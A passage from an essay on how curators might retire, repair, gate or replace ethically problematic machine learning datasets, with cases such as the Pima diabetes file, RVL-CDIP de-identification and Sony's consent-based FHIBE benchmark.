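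Retiring a dataset does hinder research, because researchers can't directly compare scores on a replacement with the old ones. People who study the effects of AI also lose access to the data. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose criticism led to the removal of many offensive labels from ImageNet, worried about datasets disappearing because it is important to be able to examine the data behind systems that affect everyday life. A closed archive would preserve access for this kind of research without keeping the dataset in general use.

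Many old scores were never comparable. *TabArena* examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found that researchers had often used the same name for versions with different columns or a different outcome to predict. It ran 16 models on the 51 datasets it accepted instead of relying on published scores, though two of the models could not handle every dataset.

A curator who replaces a dataset can rerun the most important older methods on the new one. This takes little computing for a table with a few hundred rows but a lot for very large models, and it may be impossible if nobody kept the code. Numbering the versions also helps readers see when two scores come from different data. The need to compare scores is therefore a reason to retire a dataset carefully, with some overlap between the old and the new, but it doesn't justify keeping the old one for ever.

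### Six options for a curator

| Option | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep with a warning | Users learn about the problem, and old scores stay comparable | People can ignore the warning or find a copy without it |
| Gate access | The curator knows who has the data and can set conditions | Earlier public copies stay public |
| Repair | Removes the harmful part and keeps the task | Doesn't supply consent that was missing |
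| Replace | Gives researchers something else to use | Takes time and money, and the new data may have problems too |
| Delete | Ends official distribution | May destroy something the community wants |
| Ask the community first | Lets the people concerned decide | Can be slow, and some groups have nobody to ask |

Warnings are easy to add but also easy to ignore. In 2019 the curators of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a notice that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for a commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their scores on the dataset. The notice has no legal force, but it gives buyers a reason to distrust such advertisements.

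Replacement has made the most progress with faces. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that models trained on recent artificial faces match or beat those trained on CASIA-WebFace, a popular collection of real ones. But *VariFace* (2024), which presents a method for generating artificial faces, acknowledges that the best methods still learn from real photographs. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) reports that the generated pictures can leak information about the people in those photographs. For diabetes, there are already better replacements in datasets like AI-READI, whose participants knew they were contributing to AI research.

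A curator who deletes a dataset out of respect for a community, but without asking it, still makes the decision for that community. The Akimel O'odham might want the Pima file deleted, renamed, corrected, or kept as evidence of what others did with their records. The UCI repository delisted the file and BeyondArena excluded it, with no public sign that either asked the Akimel O'odham first.

A curator who is unsure can suspend downloads, keep a sealed copy and write to the community. The curator also makes this decision without the community, but the community can reverse it as long as a good copy survives. For groups with no representatives, such as the defendants in the COMPAS data, the curator will have to decide alone and should at least publish the reasons.

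### Repairing RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for programs that sort scanned documents into types, such as letters, invoices and resumes. Its 400,000 pages come from an archive that lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to make public. People who sent a resume to one of these companies in the 1970s could not have foreseen that it would end up in a machine learning dataset.

Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that 15,956 of the dataset's pages, or 4%, contain sensitive personal information. This includes 12,800 dates of birth and 2,342 Social Security numbers, which someone could use with a name and address to commit identity fraud. Nine people found these details by hand because automatic tools were too unreliable, and one tool missed about 30% of the documents with a Social Security number. The team chose not to hire online workers because that would have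 shown the documents to many more strangers.

Larson and Leach's software erases each personal detail and writes in an invented one of the same kind, in a matching typeface and with imitation scanner noise. Covering the details with black boxes would ruin the page for other tasks, such as asking a program to find the date of birth on a form. Invented details also give some protection to any real ones the team missed, because a reader can't tell which are which. For about 4% of the entries, including descriptions of people's health, the software had no suitable replacement and left a blank.

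Larson and Leach then ran a document classifier on 445 resumes before and after de-identification. It assigned every resume to the same type both times, and its confidence changed by an average of only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop was about 0.30. The test covered only one classifier and one type of document, but the result is encouraging because resumes contain the most concentrated personal details. Larson and Leach concluded that there is no research reason to prefer the original pages, and they now distribute the de-identified version by default.

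The audit also casts doubt on the old scores that a curator might want to preserve. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test pages are typical, a program that classified every page correctly would score only about 89.5%, yet the best published score is 98.8%. The leading programs seem to have learned the dataset's mistakes, so very little is lost if new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

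The repair leaves most names on the pages and the original version in circulation, and nobody asked the people concerned. Contacting them would have been difficult and would have meant tracing them through the details the team wanted to remove. Larson and Leach have protected these people's privacy quite well, but the documents are still used because of a lawsuit against their employers, not because the people themselves agreed.

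Less careful repairs can leave people fully identifiable. An updated version of *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024), a paper about a large collection of arguments from debating competitions, reports that Hugging Face delisted the dataset in May 2026 because it identified the debaters. The developers had shortened the debaters' names to two letters, but another column contained the original file names, with full surnames and schools. In total, 26 columns identified people or led to information that did. An anonymised version of the dataset returned two months later.

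### What repositories and benchmark curators require

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Donation Policy* now requires donors to have explicit permission to make a dataset public. If the donor did not collect the data, the original collector must consent to the donation. Donors must also remove information that could identify individuals. Under these rules, Vincent Sigillito would have needed the agreement of the institute that ran the diabetes study before he donated the Pima file in 1990, but not the agreement of the women or their community, whom the policy doesn't mention.

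The repository then releases every dataset under a standard licence that allows any use, as long as the user gives credit. A donor therefore can't keep a promise that the data will be used only for diabetes research, for example. The licence is irrevocable, so if the repository later retires a dataset, people who already have it can still use it under the same terms.

*TabArena*'s rule against datasets that raise ethical concerns goes further, but it depends on what the curators notice. Two of them inspected the datasets by hand, and the Pima file passed in 2025, although *TabArena*'s successor excluded it a year later. *TabArena* also requires that anyone be able to download a dataset without an account, because the tests run automatically. Unfortunately, this excludes every dataset with gated access, so a community that insists on approving users can't have its data in the benchmark, while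 data that somebody released without asking the community can qualify.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires dataset submissions to include a machine-readable description. It could extend this rule to datasets that their curators have withdrawn, so that software warns anyone who downloads one. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) advise in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* that a team can't use survey answers if it forgot to have the participants sign an agreement. They also recommend an ethics committee that includes people who represent the subjects. Their guidance is voluntary and meant for new datasets.

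Few curators have a procedure for retiring a dataset. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni et al., 2021, revised 2022) proposes one. A curator would publish a report covering the risks behind the decision, ways to limit the disruption, the appeal process, the timetable, what will happen to the data afterwards, and what conferences and journals should check. A central repository would list datasets that curators had changed or retired. Someone who came across a copy of DukeMTMC could then have quickly found out that its creators had withdrawn it and why. The right to appeal matters because a community might object to losing a dataset it finds useful.

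Many old benchmarks no longer have an active curator who could write such a report. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) therefore proposes letting others, including government agencies and public-interest groups, retire an abandoned benchmark if they explain their reasons. Tribal governments would presumably qualify, so the Gila River Indian Community could publish a notice retiring the Pima dataset.

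A notice works only if somebody checks for it. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences require authors to check whether their datasets have been retired. This is probably the most effective measure available, because researchers can ignore a missing web page but not a condition of acceptance.

### FHIBE

Planning for withdrawal is much easier before any data is collected. In November 2025 Sony's research division, Sony AI, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs for testing whether programs that analyse pictures of people work equally well for everyone. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts the benchmark with the usual practice of collecting pictures from the web without permission or payment.

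The dataset contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, participants received detailed information about the project and its possible risks before they agreed. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that they were paid, and EMARKETER's *Sony AI launches consent-based data set to expose algorithmic bias* reports that they can have their images removed on request.

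FHIBE has about one picture for every thousand in MS-Celeb-1M. That is far too few to train a modern face recognition program from scratch, but testing needs much less data than training. Sony's project suggests that asking everyone for consent is feasible for many benchmarks, though it may be impractical for web-scale training data.

Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) describes the dataset as three years in the making, and few universities could pay for one like it. Sony also sells cameras and image-analysis software, so it has an interest in how people measure bias, though anyone can inspect the images and disagree.

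FHIBE is small for some of its purposes. It has two thousand people from 81 places, an average of about 25 from each. For a program that is correct for 90% of people, a test on 25 people has a standard error of six percentage points, so FHIBE is better for comparing large groups than single countries. Withdrawals could make this worse. Losing 20 people would shrink the whole dataset by only 1%, but it could remove almost everyone from one country.

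FHIBE is also freely available, so Sony can't retrieve a picture from someone who has already downloaded it. FHIBE relies on individual consent, which suits volunteers from 81 countries who have no common government but would not be enough for a dataset named after one small community.
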